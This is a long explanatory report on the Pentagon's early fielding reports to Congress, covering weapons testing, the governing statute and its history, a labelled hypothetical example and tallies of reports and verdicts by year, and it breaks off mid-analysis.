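# Early fielding reports: telling Congress that a weapon was deployed before its operational tests were finished

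## How the Pentagon tests weapons and why some are fielded first

The head of the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sends Congress an early fielding report when the armed forces put a major weapon into operational use before its initial operational testing is complete. Initial operational testing is a field trial in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions, and a major weapon must go through it before the military may buy it in full quantity. Early fielding is legal, but the head of DOT&E ("the Director") must report it to Congress. This reporting requirement could also be a model for releases of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whose developers largely decide for themselves when testing has gone far enough.

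### Three kinds of test

The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) went through every kind of test in roughly the usual order. BAE Systems builds the tracked vehicle in five variants: a cargo carrier, a command post, a mortar carrier, an ambulance and a mobile treatment room.

Developmental testing checks a design against its technical specifications and its contract. Engineers are often still changing the design at this stage, and the manufacturer may run the tests itself on prototypes, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that wants stricter weapons testing. *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to future generations* (Schauer, 2023) describes several AMPVs running up simulated mission miles in Arizona over pavement, gravel and "punishing desert washboard". Specialists do this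 work. The Yuma centre sent its own vehicle operators, mechanics and a data collector with experience of testing the AMPV to a jungle trial in Panama, the military news service DVIDS reported.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The manufacturer's staff may take part only as far as they would support the weapon in a real deployment. *Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)*, DOT&E's yearly entry on the vehicle, reports that in July 2022 units from an armoured brigade took AMPVs on tactical missions against a near-peer opposing force, in conditions that included electronic warfare and cyberattack.

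Ordinary handling can expose faults that proving-ground tests don't reveal. In the 1990s, DOT&E required soldiers to carry the Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile, over a representative distance before firing it. Missiles then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the failure to badly designed wiring in a restraining pin. GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes the episode in *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of DOT&E.

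In live fire testing, testers either shoot at a vehicle loaded as for combat, to learn what happens to it and its crew, or fire a weapon at realistic targets, to learn what it destroys. The Army ran 35 live fire tests on complete AMPVs between May 2021 and May 2022. One finding was that the automatic fire extinguishers went off when they should not have. In Javelin's live fire tests, the main warhead penetrated about 100 millimetres less armour than expected because of a slightly thicker bulkhead and a second supplier's different way of making the warhead liner, according to FAS's *Javelin Antitank Missile*. Engineers restored the lost penetration by thinning the bulkhead.

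### Low-rate production, the test, and the full-rate decision

A major programme, meaning one above a cost threshold in law or one that the Director designates, goes through two production decisions. The first approves low-rate production, a limited run that supplies test articles and the first units. According to POGO, this run is in many cases capped at about a tenth of the total purchase. The second, the full-rate decision, allows the government to contract for economic quantities once the design is stable and the production process has been validated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* (2023). Initial operational testing comes between the two decisions, and the programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the Director's report on that testing has reached the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

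The AMPV took almost five years to get through this part of the sequence. In September 2018 soldiers tried prototypes in a "limited user test", a smaller operational trial that informs an early decision and cannot replace the initial operational test. DOT&E and the Army's testers identified 24 items for BAE to correct. The Army still approved low-rate production in January 2019, which is normal, because the corrections were due to be evaluated in the later test.

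BAE had trouble starting production, and the pandemic made it worse, so the initial operational test moved from 2021 to July 2022. In the meantime the programme office worked on reliability failures, and DOT&E noted in an earlier edition of its entry that some faults from the user test kept coming back in production testing. DOT&E gave no verdict for months after the July test because, it explained that year, analysts were still working through the data. The report went to Congress in January 2023, and the full-rate decision followed in July. The programme office still planned to verify its reliability fixes in 2024.

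Once low-rate production starts, weapons of more or less final design exist, but testers have not finished finding out how they perform in combat conditions. GAO complained in 1997 that numerous systems had entered low-rate production without enough testing to show that they would work as promised. Early fielding puts some weapons from low-rate production into use before operational testing is finished.

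### What the verdicts mean

Readers of the Director's reports easily confuse judgements of a test with judgements of the system being tested. "Adequate" means the test was good enough to support a judgement of the system, while "effective", "suitable" and "survivable" describe the system itself.

*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs this work, gives the current definitions. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions against opposition, so a well-made weapon would score badly if troops could not use it well in battle. Suitability is the degree to which the military can field the system and keep it operating, and includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and supply. Survivability is whether the system and its users can survive an attack, such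 as shelling, jamming or a cyberattack, and resume the mission. Systems that fire on targets are also evaluated for lethality.

DOT&E judged the AMPV's testing adequate and the vehicle effective, suitable and, with reactive armour tiles fitted, survivable against specified physical threats. A classified annex covers its weaknesses to cyberattack and jamming. DOT&E also reported several problems. Medical staff in the treatment variant had to work hunched over or on their knees because the roof was too low, and debris filled the floor tracks along which the treatment table slides. The vehicle also missed one of its reliability requirements, though DOT&E estimated that this cut the chance of completing a mission by less than 5 percent.

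A well-run test can show that a weapon falls short, since finding problems is part of its purpose. The Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light, open troop carrier, went through its initial operational test with a rifle company driving it. The test gave DOT&E enough information to judge the vehicle effective for moving troops where no serious enemy threatened them, but not for combat against a near-peer opponent, according to Army Times' *US Army vows to tackle infantry squad vehicle problems ahead of production* (2022). The vehicle was also not suitable. Breaking Defense (2022) listed cracked and bent seat frames, loss of steering and overheating engines, with most of the failures occurring in the desert at Yuma, and reported that the vehicle could not carry the supplies a unit needs for 72 hours.

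The two judgements also differ in the totals. Of the 26 evaluations in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 16 rested on adequate testing, but the office found only 4 of 11 systems effective, 3 of 13 suitable and 6 of 12 survivable. The denominators are smaller because some reports left a verdict out of scope and ten others lacked the data for at least one. Those ten arose from early fielding and early operational testing, so the effectiveness of a weapon fielded early is often still unknown.

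The law requires the full-rate production decision to wait for the Director's report, but a negative report does not block production. GAO reports that the M1A2 tank was approved for full-rate production after DOT&E had found it unreliable and unsafe, with a turret that moved without command and a machine gun that fired inadvertently.

### Why Congress wanted an outsider

Congress created DOT&E in September 1983 despite vehement objections from Pentagon leaders and the defense industry, according to *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* from the Stimson Center. POGO links the law to a series of embarrassments, including the Sergeant York air defense gun and the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat. The underlying complaint, according to GAO, was that the officials who bought weapons also oversaw their testing, and that this conflict of interest led to inadequate tests and to new systems that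 performed poorly in the field.

At a hearing that June, Senator William Roth argued that contractors want to reach production as fast as possible, and that officers and civilians in the Pentagon do too, because their reputations are at stake. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints his statement. The effort to reform testing had support from conservatives as well as from groups like POGO. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Foelber and Hamm called the effort long overdue.

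The statute is meant to shield the Director from those motives. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, subject to Senate confirmation, and must give both Houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director may take views straight to the Secretary of Defense (the "Secretary of War" in the department's latest documents) without any other official's approval, and the office is independent of everyone in the department responsible for buying weapons. It may advise on developmental testing but not take responsibility for it. Its reports go to Congress as well as to the Secretary. Congress made live fire testing compulsory a little later, in 1986, after an Air Force colonel, James Burton, had struggled for years to get the Army to fire real antitank weapons at a fuelled and loaded Bradley troop carrier. A 1994 act moved oversight of live fire testing to DOT&E.

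Each service has its own operational test agency, which reports to the service's chief and runs the tests in the field with troops and equipment. DOT&E approves the plan beforehand, may send observers, has access to all the records, and then does its own analysis. Its conclusions can differ from the service's. The Air Force sent Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks ground vehicles, on operations over Bosnia. Afterward, Air Force testers called the system "suitable with deficiencies", but DOT&E called it unsuitable as tested and noted that it had demonstrated only 18 of 71 performance criteria.

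GAO concluded that DOT&E was effective mainly because it was independent. Programme managers have to balance performance against cost and schedule, while DOT&E is responsible only for the operational testing of performance. GAO based its conclusion on thirteen case studies of systems chosen because DOT&E was known to have affected them. The cases are good evidence that an independent tester can make a difference, but weak evidence of how often it does. The services thought much of the extra testing was unnecessary or unaffordable, and GAO admitted that it could not tell whether the added data had been worth the time and money. The Secretary of Defense cut the office's staff by more than half in May 2025.

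### How weapons come to be fielded early

The simplest case of early fielding is a wartime request. When troops in a conflict need equipment sooner than the normal process would deliver it, the Pentagon has an urgent process for equipment that it can field in less than two years. Testers then do a shorter operational assessment, tailored to the one theatre where the equipment will be used. They assess the rest after deployment, when users can also report problems.

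Ships and aircraft may be deployed before testing is finished simply because they are already built and a deployment is due. Their tests can be very large. For the LPD-17, an amphibious assault ship, the Navy had proposed some steaming at sea and a few landing craft operations, but DOT&E insisted on a full-scale assault with landing craft, aircraft, ground equipment and troops. A test like that takes time to arrange, and a crewed ship can deploy in the meantime. Deployment can also displace testing. Joint STARS was due to join exercises at the Army's National Training Center, which DOT&E had encouraged to make the test more realistic, but the aircraft went to Bosnia instead.

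With software, the equipment may have been in service for years and only the version is new. The Pentagon's software route requires a programme to deliver a first usable capability within a year of committing funds and new capabilities at least annually after that, and it encourages more frequent releases. Depending on how critical a release is to the mission, it may get a full initial operational test or only an operational assessment. A unit that receives an update before operational testing of that version is complete is relying on partly untested software, even on familiar hardware.

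Middle tier programmes follow a faster acquisition route for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. They have an "operational demonstration" instead of an initial operational test, and it can support a first production decision. If the system is going straight into lasting service, testers must plan the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test. If the programme will move to another acquisition route later, a preliminary evaluation is enough, and troops may already be using the system when the fuller test takes place.

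A weapon with partial capability now may be more useful than a proven one that arrives after the fighting is over, especially when troops would otherwise have older equipment or none. Use in the field can also reveal things that no test range will. DOT&E's own annual report for 2025 lists the rapid fielding of new capability among the Secretary's top priorities. Roth saw "many benefits" in moving fast, as long as someone independent checked what the weapon could do.

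## What the law requires when a weapon is used before its tests are done

Section 4171(b) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets a stricter rule for mass production than for early use. Under paragraph (4), the Pentagon may not approve full-rate production until Congress has the Director's report on the programme. Under paragraph (5), the military may decide to put the weapon into use before Congress has a report, but the Director must send one "as soon as practicable" after that decision.

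### A gate and a notice

Both paragraphs refer to the report described in paragraph (2). The Director analyses the operational test results for each major programme and, "at the conclusion of such testing", writes the report. In it, the Director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat.

| | Gate: paragraph (4) | Notice: paragraph (5) |
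|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A final decision to go beyond low-rate production | An earlier decision to put the programme into operational use, or to make procurement funds available for it |
| Author | The Director | The Director |
| Recipients | The Secretary of Defense, the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and the congressional defense committees | The Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees |
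| Content | Opinions on the test and on the system, plus any further information on its capabilities | The same report, by cross-reference |
| Deadline | Before the full-rate decision | As soon as practicable after the decision to use or fund |
| If the report is late | The full-rate decision has to wait | The weapon stays in use |

The congressional defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each House. Paragraph (3) requires the Director to send them exactly the report the Secretary received. The Secretary may attach comments but may not edit the text. Since paragraph (5) calls for the report described in paragraph (2), the ban on editing should apply to early fielding reports too.

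Full production has to wait for the test and the Director's report, so officials who want it have a reason to finish the test and help the Director finish the report. A late notice of early fielding has no consequences for them. Paragraph (5) also doesn't define "operational use" or require the official who fields a weapon to tell the Director. The Director has to find out through the office's ordinary contact with the programme and its right of access to Pentagon records.

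Section 4171(a) also bars many major weapons from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete, though this rule doesn't stop early fielding either. A study based wholly on computer models, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as that testing.

### Where the notice came from

The gate dates from the 1983 law that created the Director's post, and was originally part of the Director's charter. In October 1986 Congress added a separate rule, now in section 4171(a), that major programmes must complete initial operational testing before they leave low-rate production. Congress put this rule in the new section on live fire testing, then in 1989 moved the gate and this rule into a section of their own. The notice came much later, in October 2006, when section 231 of the *John Warner National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* (2006) added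 paragraph (5). Section 231 also rewrote paragraph (2) so that the Director could include further information on a weapon's capabilities.

Charles McQueary, who had become Director that July, discussed the change in DOT&E's *FY 2006 Annual Report* (2006). The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were putting pressure on the practice of testing equipment before fielding it. McQueary praised "heroic efforts" to test and deliver equipment against roadside bombs quickly, but he had also seen the Pentagon field systems that were not effective or not suitable. Of the 26 reports DOT&E had written for full-rate production decisions in the previous three years, nine had found the system unsuitable. He wanted to keep up with the troops' needs while keeping the old rule of "fly before you buy", which he adapted to "fly before you field".

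McQueary wanted the Pentagon's leaders to have an assessment when they decided whether to field a weapon, and he wanted commanders to know its limits. The gate could not ensure this, because it applies to the full-rate decision, and troops may be using an early version in combat long before then. Paragraph (5) doesn't list commanders as recipients of early fielding reports, but a later DOT&E annual report described new contacts set up in each combatant command so that commanders could get the findings.

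Other parts of section 231 suggest the same wartime concern. Congress told the Director to advise on testing force protection equipment, such as helmets and body armour, and ordered a review of how testing principles should apply to newer ways of buying weapons. In 2008 Congress repealed the duty to advise on protective equipment but kept the notice requirement. All this makes rapid wartime fielding the most likely reason for paragraph (5), although McQueary was describing the change from inside the Pentagon, not explaining Congress's motives.

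The wording of paragraph (5) appears to have stayed the same since 2006. The legal publisher Counsel Stack has an online copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, with an amendment history that ends in December 2021. It shows no change to the paragraph after 2006 except the section's new number. The copy is undated, so it may predate any change in the defense acts for fiscal 2026 or 2027. Congress does seem to have amended section 139, the Director's general charter, in recent years. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a summary of a later release of that section, mentions a power to hire federally funded research centres that the 2022 text lacks.

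### A final report on unfinished tests

Paragraph (5) calls for a report that the Director writes when testing ends, even though testing has not ended. The sensible reading is that the Director reports on whatever testing has taken place so far. If the Director waited until testing ended, the notice would reach Congress together with the report that the gate requires anyway, and paragraph (5) would add almost nothing. Section 231's other change also fits this reading, since it lets the Director add information "based on the testing conducted".

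DOT&E has taken this view from the start. McQueary summarised the new duty as submitting "a report" on the programme and left out the cross-reference. When full operational testing was not feasible before fielding, he expected to learn something from developmental tests, "albeit with less confidence", if they were realistic enough. A later Director wrote in DOT&E's annual introduction that the office had used all available data on systems fielded rapidly in Iraq and Afghanistan.

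For example, DOT&E sent Congress an early fielding report in November 2024 on the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, a pod that Navy aircraft carry to jam enemy radars. That report was provisional, and the full report on the jammer's initial operational testing followed in July 2025.

The practice of writing two reports also guards against a loophole. Paragraphs (4) and (5) both require the report on the programme "under paragraph (2)", so on a strictly literal reading, an early fielding report could meet the reporting requirement for full-rate production, and the Pentagon could approve that production before the tests were finished. Section 4171(a) prevents this for the weapons it covers by separately requiring completed tests. The Department of Defense's December 2024 instruction on operational testing also requires a major programme to have the Director's report on initial operational testing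 before it goes beyond low-rate production.

### The procurement money trigger

A decision to "make procurement funds available" triggers the notice even if nobody has used the weapon. The services normally pay for low-rate production with procurement money, so on a literal reading the law would require a report to Congress on almost every major programme years before its initial operational test. For example, the Army approved low-rate production of the AMPV in January 2019 and planned the test for 2021, so a report would have been due soon after the approval.

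DOT&E doesn't seem to apply the trigger literally. Its *Congressional Reports Overview*, which covers fiscal 2007, repeats both triggers but calls the resulting documents "Early Fielding Reports". The office wrote three of them that year while overseeing 288 programmes. Many of the 288 would not have been in low-rate production, and 43 were information systems, but a literal reading would still have required far more than three reports.

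The office also treats production and fielding as separate decisions. Its entry on the *AC-130J Ghostrider*, a gunship, describes an operational evaluation that ran from December 2015 to March 2016. The evaluation was meant to support both Milestone C, the decision to enter production and deployment, and a decision on early fielding. Special Operations Command then chose not to field that version early. If production funding alone required an early fielding report, that choice would not have affected whether one was due.

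Another possibility is that DOT&E meets the money trigger with its reports on operational assessments, but Congress was evidently not getting a report each time a programme moved into production. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E prepared one such report for Congress and eleven that were not sent to it.

There is a good practical case for the narrow reading, because applying the trigger literally would produce a stream of reports on weapons that no unit had yet received, and many of those reports would contain little operational evidence. But under DOT&E's practice, the committees may have to wait until troops are using a weapon to learn how much is known about it. With a report at the start of low-rate production, the stage that GAO complained about in 1997, they would learn this before the Pentagon had spent most of the money.

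### What the Pentagon's own rules add

The 2024 instruction lists section 4171 among the Director's authorities, but its glossary does not define an early fielding report. The instruction deals mainly with the evidence for a fielding decision. The services' test agencies may use an operational assessment to support early fielding, but they must determine whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable, as they would for full-rate production. For interim decisions, such as Milestone C, the instruction requires only a preliminary judgement.

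A full verdict is hard to reach on a weapon whose testing is incomplete. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 evaluations showed that the data are often insufficient for one.

The instruction has stricter timing requirements than the statute. The test agencies must deliver their reports in time for the decision that the test is meant to inform, and the Director's report is supposed to "support" a fielding decision, which implies that it should come first. Under the statute, a report that comes after the decision still satisfies paragraph (5). But even under the instruction, a missing report does not generally stop a weapon from going into use.

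The exception is the urgent route for wartime requests, where DOT&E has a say before some weapons are fielded. The official in charge must decide whether the equipment performs satisfactorily and is ready to deploy, and needs DOT&E's agreement if the office oversees the programme, according to *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for buyers. This check comes from Pentagon policy, not section 4171, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

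### Which programmes the duty covers

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines a major programme for both the gate and the notice in section 4171(b). It lets the Director designate programmes below the cost threshold as major, and doesn't require anyone else's consent. A fairly cheap radio can therefore come under the same reporting rules as a fighter aircraft.

The instruction gives several grounds for placing a programme on DOT&E's oversight list. The programme may be close to the cost threshold, or Congress or the Pentagon may take a strong interest in it, as with critical middle tier programmes. It may also provide a critical combat capability or make "a militarily significant change to an existing system". DOT&E must formally notify the service before adding a programme to the list.

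Designating a programme doesn't bring it under section 4171(a), which covers only major weapon systems, certain large subprogrammes and elements of missile defense. The instruction's sentence about the full-rate decision also refers only to major programmes. An older instruction, reproduced in DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, applied the gate to every programme under oversight. The statute's own gate still applies to designated programmes, regardless of the instruction's wording.

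If a programme is below the cost threshold and the Director does not designate it, paragraph (5) does not require any notice to Congress when the military fields it early. In 2006 DOT&E oversaw 293 of about 1,400 Pentagon programmes with a government staff of about 45, and McQueary questioned whether the office had enough people or the right criteria for choosing programmes.

Paragraph (5) applies only to decisions made before the full-rate decision, so its wording doesn't cover upgrades to a weapon that passed that point long ago. Yet DOT&E's early fielding reports for fiscal 2025 include one on a new release for the F-22 fighter, which went out of production more than a decade ago, and one on a new system configuration for the Navy's F/A-18. The Director could treat each upgrade as a separate programme, but the oversight list includes the aircraft but not these versions. DOT&E seems to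 be following the purpose of the law more than its wording. It has also cited section 139 alongside section 231 as a basis for early fielding reports, which may give it more discretion.

DOT&E's label "early fielding report" doesn't exactly match the legal duty to report to Congress. In fiscal 2014, the office wrote one early fielding report that it did not send to Congress.

### The companion rule for live fire tests

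Congress created a similar notice for live fire testing in October 2008. Section 4172(d)(2) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies when the Pentagon decides to use a system, or to make procurement funds available for it, before Milestone C. The Secretary of Defense, not the Director, must then send the defense committees, as soon as practicable, a report on the status of the live fire testing and the full report on its results.

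This version is better drafted. The Secretary can describe the status of a test programme that is still under way, although requiring a full report raises the same difficulty as before. The money trigger also makes more sense. Low-rate production normally starts after Milestone C, so the trigger applies only to programmes that start buying unusually early. Congress did not make the same changes to paragraph (5).

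Because of the earlier cut-off, the live fire notice doesn't apply if the Army sends an armoured vehicle to war after Milestone C but before its live fire tests are complete. The Director can still discuss survivability in an early fielding report, but paragraph (2) requires an opinion only on whether the vehicle is effective and suitable.

The live fire law also has exceptions that section 4171 lacks. The Secretary may waive the full tests for a system if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the President may suspend any part of the live fire section in time of war or mobilisation. Under section 4171, the Director must still report early fielding in wartime, when it is most likely.

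### One weapon through its dates

Suppose the Army is developing the Heron, an invented armoured missile launcher that costs enough to be a major programme.

In May 2027, before Milestone C, the Army decides to send four prototype launchers to Europe. The Director must now send Congress an early fielding report, and the Secretary must send it an account of the live fire testing. The Army can ship the launchers before Congress receives either document. The Director has results from developmental tests and one short trial with soldiers, and submits the report in August, two months after the launchers arrive in Europe.

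The Heron passes Milestone C in March 2028, and the Army starts low-rate production. Read literally, paragraph (5) requires a report because procurement money is now available, but DOT&E would probably not write one, given its usual practice.

In January 2029 the Army decides to send the first production battery to the Pacific. This is a new decision to use the weapon, with a different build and in a different theatre, so the Director has good reason to report again and does so in April. The Secretary doesn't have to send a live fire notice this time because Milestone C has passed, even though testers won't finish firing at the Heron until the autumn.

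The initial operational test is due in June 2029, but the trained crews are in the Pacific, so the test slips by a year. The Army had hoped to make the full-rate decision by the end of 2029, but it can't do so without a completed test and the Director's report on it. Soldiers run the test in June 2030, and the Director's report reaches the Secretary and the committees that December. It describes the Heron as effective but not suitable, because the launchers break down too often. The live fire report has already been submitted, so the Army may approve full-rate production the next day.

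In 2033 every Heron battery receives new targeting software before testers have finished testing it. The full-rate decision is more than two years old, and the wording of paragraph (5) no longer covers the launcher. Congress will get an early fielding report only if the Director chooses to treat the update the way the office has treated the F-22's.

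## What the reports show when counted together

DOT&E now writes about twice as many early fielding reports a year as it did before 2022. Most of the recent ones concern new versions of systems already in service, like the F-22's update. The office lists its reports by title and month in each annual report. The lists leave out the findings, so they reveal little about how the weapons performed.

### The yearly count

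The fiscal year runs from October to September. An asterisk marks a report that DOT&E did not send to Congress. "Not checked" does not mean zero.

| Fiscal year | Reports | Sent to Congress | What they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | 3 | Land Warrior computer and radio set for infantry; Stryker Mobile Gun System; Mk 48 torpedo with new sonar |
| 2008 | not checked | | |
| 2009 | 4 | 4 | names not checked |
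| 2010 | 1 | 1 | name not checked |
| 2011–2013 | not checked | | |
| 2014 | 6 | 5 | Massive Ordnance Penetrator bomb; Manpack radio; Littoral Combat Ship; towed sonar for surveillance ships; torpedo defense for surface ships; JLENS balloon-borne radar* |
| 2015–2018 | not checked | | |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | Stryker Dragoon; Javelin launcher for the Stryker; Mk 48 torpedo software; DAIRCM missile defense for aircraft* |
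| 2020 | 4 | 3 | Abrams tank with Trophy, which shoots down incoming rockets; Aegis ship combat system; Over-the-Horizon ship missile; DAIRCM again* |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | FAB-T satellite terminals |
| 2022 | 6 | 6 | DAPS navigation device for soldiers; Evolved Sea Sparrow missile; Army tactical network; MedCOP medical software; Mk 54 torpedo; SM-6 missile |
| 2023 | 7 | not stated | Zumwalt destroyer; newer Abrams with Trophy; LRASM anti-ship missile; Ford aircraft carrier; Triton surveillance drone; two F/A-18 software versions |
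| 2024 | 6 | not stated | Triton update; Small Diameter Bomb II on the F/A-18; Mk 48 software for shallow water; SM-2 missile; E-2D radar aircraft software; F/A-18 software |
| 2025 | 7 | not stated | Jamming pod; F-22 release; F/A-18 software; Aegis update; Air Operations Center software; Triton update; Army rifles and their sight |

The 11 years with a count total 49 reports. The seven counted years up to 2021 average just over three reports each, and the four years since then average six and a half. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 288 in 2007 to 173 in 2025, so the rise is not a result of it overseeing more programmes.

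The unchecked years before 2017 were probably less busy than the present period. The Director at the time wrote, in an introduction that appears to belong to the fiscal 2016 annual report, that DOT&E had sent Congress more than 20 early fielding reports since 2009. Fiscal 2009, 2010 and 2014 account for ten of them. If "more than 20" means a number in the low twenties, the five unchecked years from 2011 to 2016 averaged two or three reports each. No similar total covers 2017 and 2018.

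Early fielding reports have also become more common relative to reports on finished tests. In fiscal 2007, DOT&E wrote three early fielding reports and eight reports for full-rate decisions. In fiscal 2025, it wrote seven early fielding reports and five reports on initial operational tests.

Through fiscal 2022, DOT&E listed the reports it sent to Congress separately from those it did not. In the table's years with both lists (2014 and 2019 to 2022), 3 of the 21 early fielding reports did not go to Congress, and DOT&E's lists don't include the reasons. Since fiscal 2023, DOT&E has put all its evaluations of systems in a single table. A year later, it described the recipients as "the Services, Congress, and/or the SECDEF". Readers therefore can't tell from the lists whether any of the latest 20 reports reached Congress, which is the only thing paragraph (5) requires.

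The count also depends on how DOT&E files its reports, and the true number of reports about early fielding is probably somewhat higher than 49, even for the years in the table. The table above includes a fiscal 2022 "Rapid Fielding Report" on the Army's tactical network because DOT&E filed it under early fielding, but other reports that may belong there are listed elsewhere. In September 2019 DOT&E wrote a special report on LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, as carried by the F/A-18. In March 2020 it filed another report on the missile under "quick reaction assessment", a short operational trial for a hurried fielding decision. Neither report went to Congress or appears in the count, which includes only the third LRASM report, on version 1.1 of the missile in April 2023. In 2014 DOT&E filed a report on an urgently released artillery guidance kit under operational assessments.

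### From new equipment to new versions

Of the 49 reports, 44 have names in the table. Sorted by the main thing that was new, they divide as follows.

| What the military fielded | 2007 and 2014 | 2019–2021 | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground equipment, including vehicles, radios and rifles | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ships and their equipment | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft and their equipment | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
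| Missiles, torpedoes and bombs | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Software and numbered releases | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |

None of the nine early reports covered software or numbered releases, compared with nine of the latest 13. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement, such as for the Triton drone, whose numbered releases may include new equipment as well as new code. But even if its two releases in 2024 and 2025 moved to the aircraft row, software would still account for seven of the 13.

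Nine reports from two years are limited evidence for the early period, but the Director's introduction from about 2016 supports the same picture. Its examples of what the reports had covered were helicopter countermeasures, small radios, air-to-ground munitions and "many naval systems", which are mostly equipment rather than software releases.

The table has no row for wartime equipment because a report's title shows what the military fielded but seldom why. The Army's Land Warrior and Mobile Gun System reports date from the height of the Iraq war, and the Director who wrote the introduction had made urgent needs in Iraq and Afghanistan one of the office's first priorities. Later, the Army tested Trophy for an "urgent materiel release" in fiscal 2019, and the shallow-water torpedo software of 2024 was an "urgent build". DOT&E also approved plans for quick reaction assessments of at least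 six systems in the table, including DAIRCM, the Over-the-Horizon missile and the SM-2. The early fielding reports on those systems could draw on a trial with an operational purpose as well as the developer's tests.

From fiscal 2023 to 2025, 16 of the 20 early fielding reports concerned Navy ships, aircraft or weapons, including all six in 2024. DOT&E doesn't explain why. The Navy may field more systems early, or it may ask for assessments more often than the other services.

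There are also more reports than weapons. Six systems account for 16 of the 44 named reports: the F/A-18 with four, Triton and the Mk 48 torpedo with three each, and Aegis, Trophy and DAIRCM with two each. An office that reports on every release will write more reports than one that reports only on new weapons, even if troops take on no more risk. This probably explains some of the growth since 2022.

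### How long the early report stands alone

The lists show that years can pass before a report on the completed operational test replaces an early fielding report. Of the named reports, 22 date from fiscal 2019 to 2023. By September 2025, DOT&E had listed a report on a completed operational test for only five of those systems.

The wait was shortest for the Mk 54 torpedo, at ten months. It was 28 months for the navigation device, and the later report on that device concerned a second-generation model. The wait was 31 months for the Mk 48 torpedo's software, 32 for the medical software and 34 for the Stryker's Javelin launcher.

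The other 17 reports have no clear match. The tests may still have happened, since a later report may be classified or have a different title. The military may also have dropped or replaced the system. The Over-the-Horizon missile is a clearer case of delay. Its early fielding report dates from February 2020, and DOT&E approved a plan for its initial operational test in the same fiscal year. More than five years later, the weapon was still on the oversight list, and no report on that test had appeared in the lists of reports.

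A new version of software can come out before anyone reports on a full test of the old one. DOT&E wrote an early fielding report on the F/A-18's H18 software in August 2023. It wrote others on the second and third releases in September 2024 and March 2025, and listed no report on a completed test of H18 in between. For a system updated this often, early fielding reports may be the only independent assessments Congress receives.

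### The 2025 evaluations and the nine years before

DOT&E publishes totals for its findings, but it pools early fielding reports with all its other system evaluations. Only seven of the 28 evaluations in fiscal 2025 were early fielding reports. The rest included five reports on initial operational tests, five on follow-on tests, four operational assessments and three live fire reports.

The table below compares the 2025 results with those for 2016 to 2024. The

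 earlier totals are the sum of DOT&E's figures for 2016–2023 and those for 2024. For effectiveness, suitability and survivability, they match the nine-year totals that DOT&E published a year later.

| Judgement | 2025: yes | partly | no | 2016–2024: yes | partly | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test adequate | 16 of 26 (62%) | 6 | 4 | 185 of 280 (66%) | 65 | 30 |
| System effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 (53%) | 51 | 27 |
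| System suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 (48%) | 24 | 58 |
| System survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 (30%) | 35 | 57 |

The quality of the testing barely changed. DOT&E listed a lack of operational testing before early fielding first among the reasons ten tests fell short of adequate in 2025. It also cited differences between the systems tested and the systems fielded, poor modelling, too little data and test ranges that could not provide realistic conditions. In 2024, it had also cited missing or too narrow testing before early fielding. The office did not count how many tests each cause affected in either year, so early fielding might explain most of the ten shortfalls or only a few.

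The systems did worse than usual on effectiveness and suitability, but better on survivability. The unsuitable ones had trouble with reliability, availability, safety or training. The systems that were not survivable, or only partly so, were mainly vulnerable to cyberattack.

These differences are weaker evidence of change than they appear, because each is based on no more than 13 systems. If every system in 2025 had the same chance of a good verdict as the average system of the previous nine years, four or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective about one year in five, and six or more of 12 would be found survivable about one year in eight. Three or fewer of 13 would be found suitable only about one year in 17, but one result this unusual among three measures is not very surprising. In 2024 the office found 7 of 12 systems suitable, above the long-run average, so the rate fell from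 58 to 23 percent in one year.

The calculation also treats the systems as a random sample, but DOT&E chooses which programmes to oversee, and the year's results depend on which tests finish. A weapon may get a follow-on test because its first test went badly. A year with many such weapons could look worse than the one before even if the weapons the Pentagon buys had not got worse.

### How many early fielding reports reach a verdict

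Ten of the 28 reports lacked the data for at least one verdict, and eight deliberately omitted at least one, in some cases because an earlier report had covered the matter.

The lists don't show which reports these were, so the share of early fielding reports with any verdict at all can't be worked out exactly. The totals do set a limit for effectiveness in 2025:

1. DOT&E judged effectiveness in 11 of the 28 reports, which leaves 17 without a verdict.
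2. Even if all eight reports with planned omissions left out effectiveness, at least nine others must have lacked the data to judge it.
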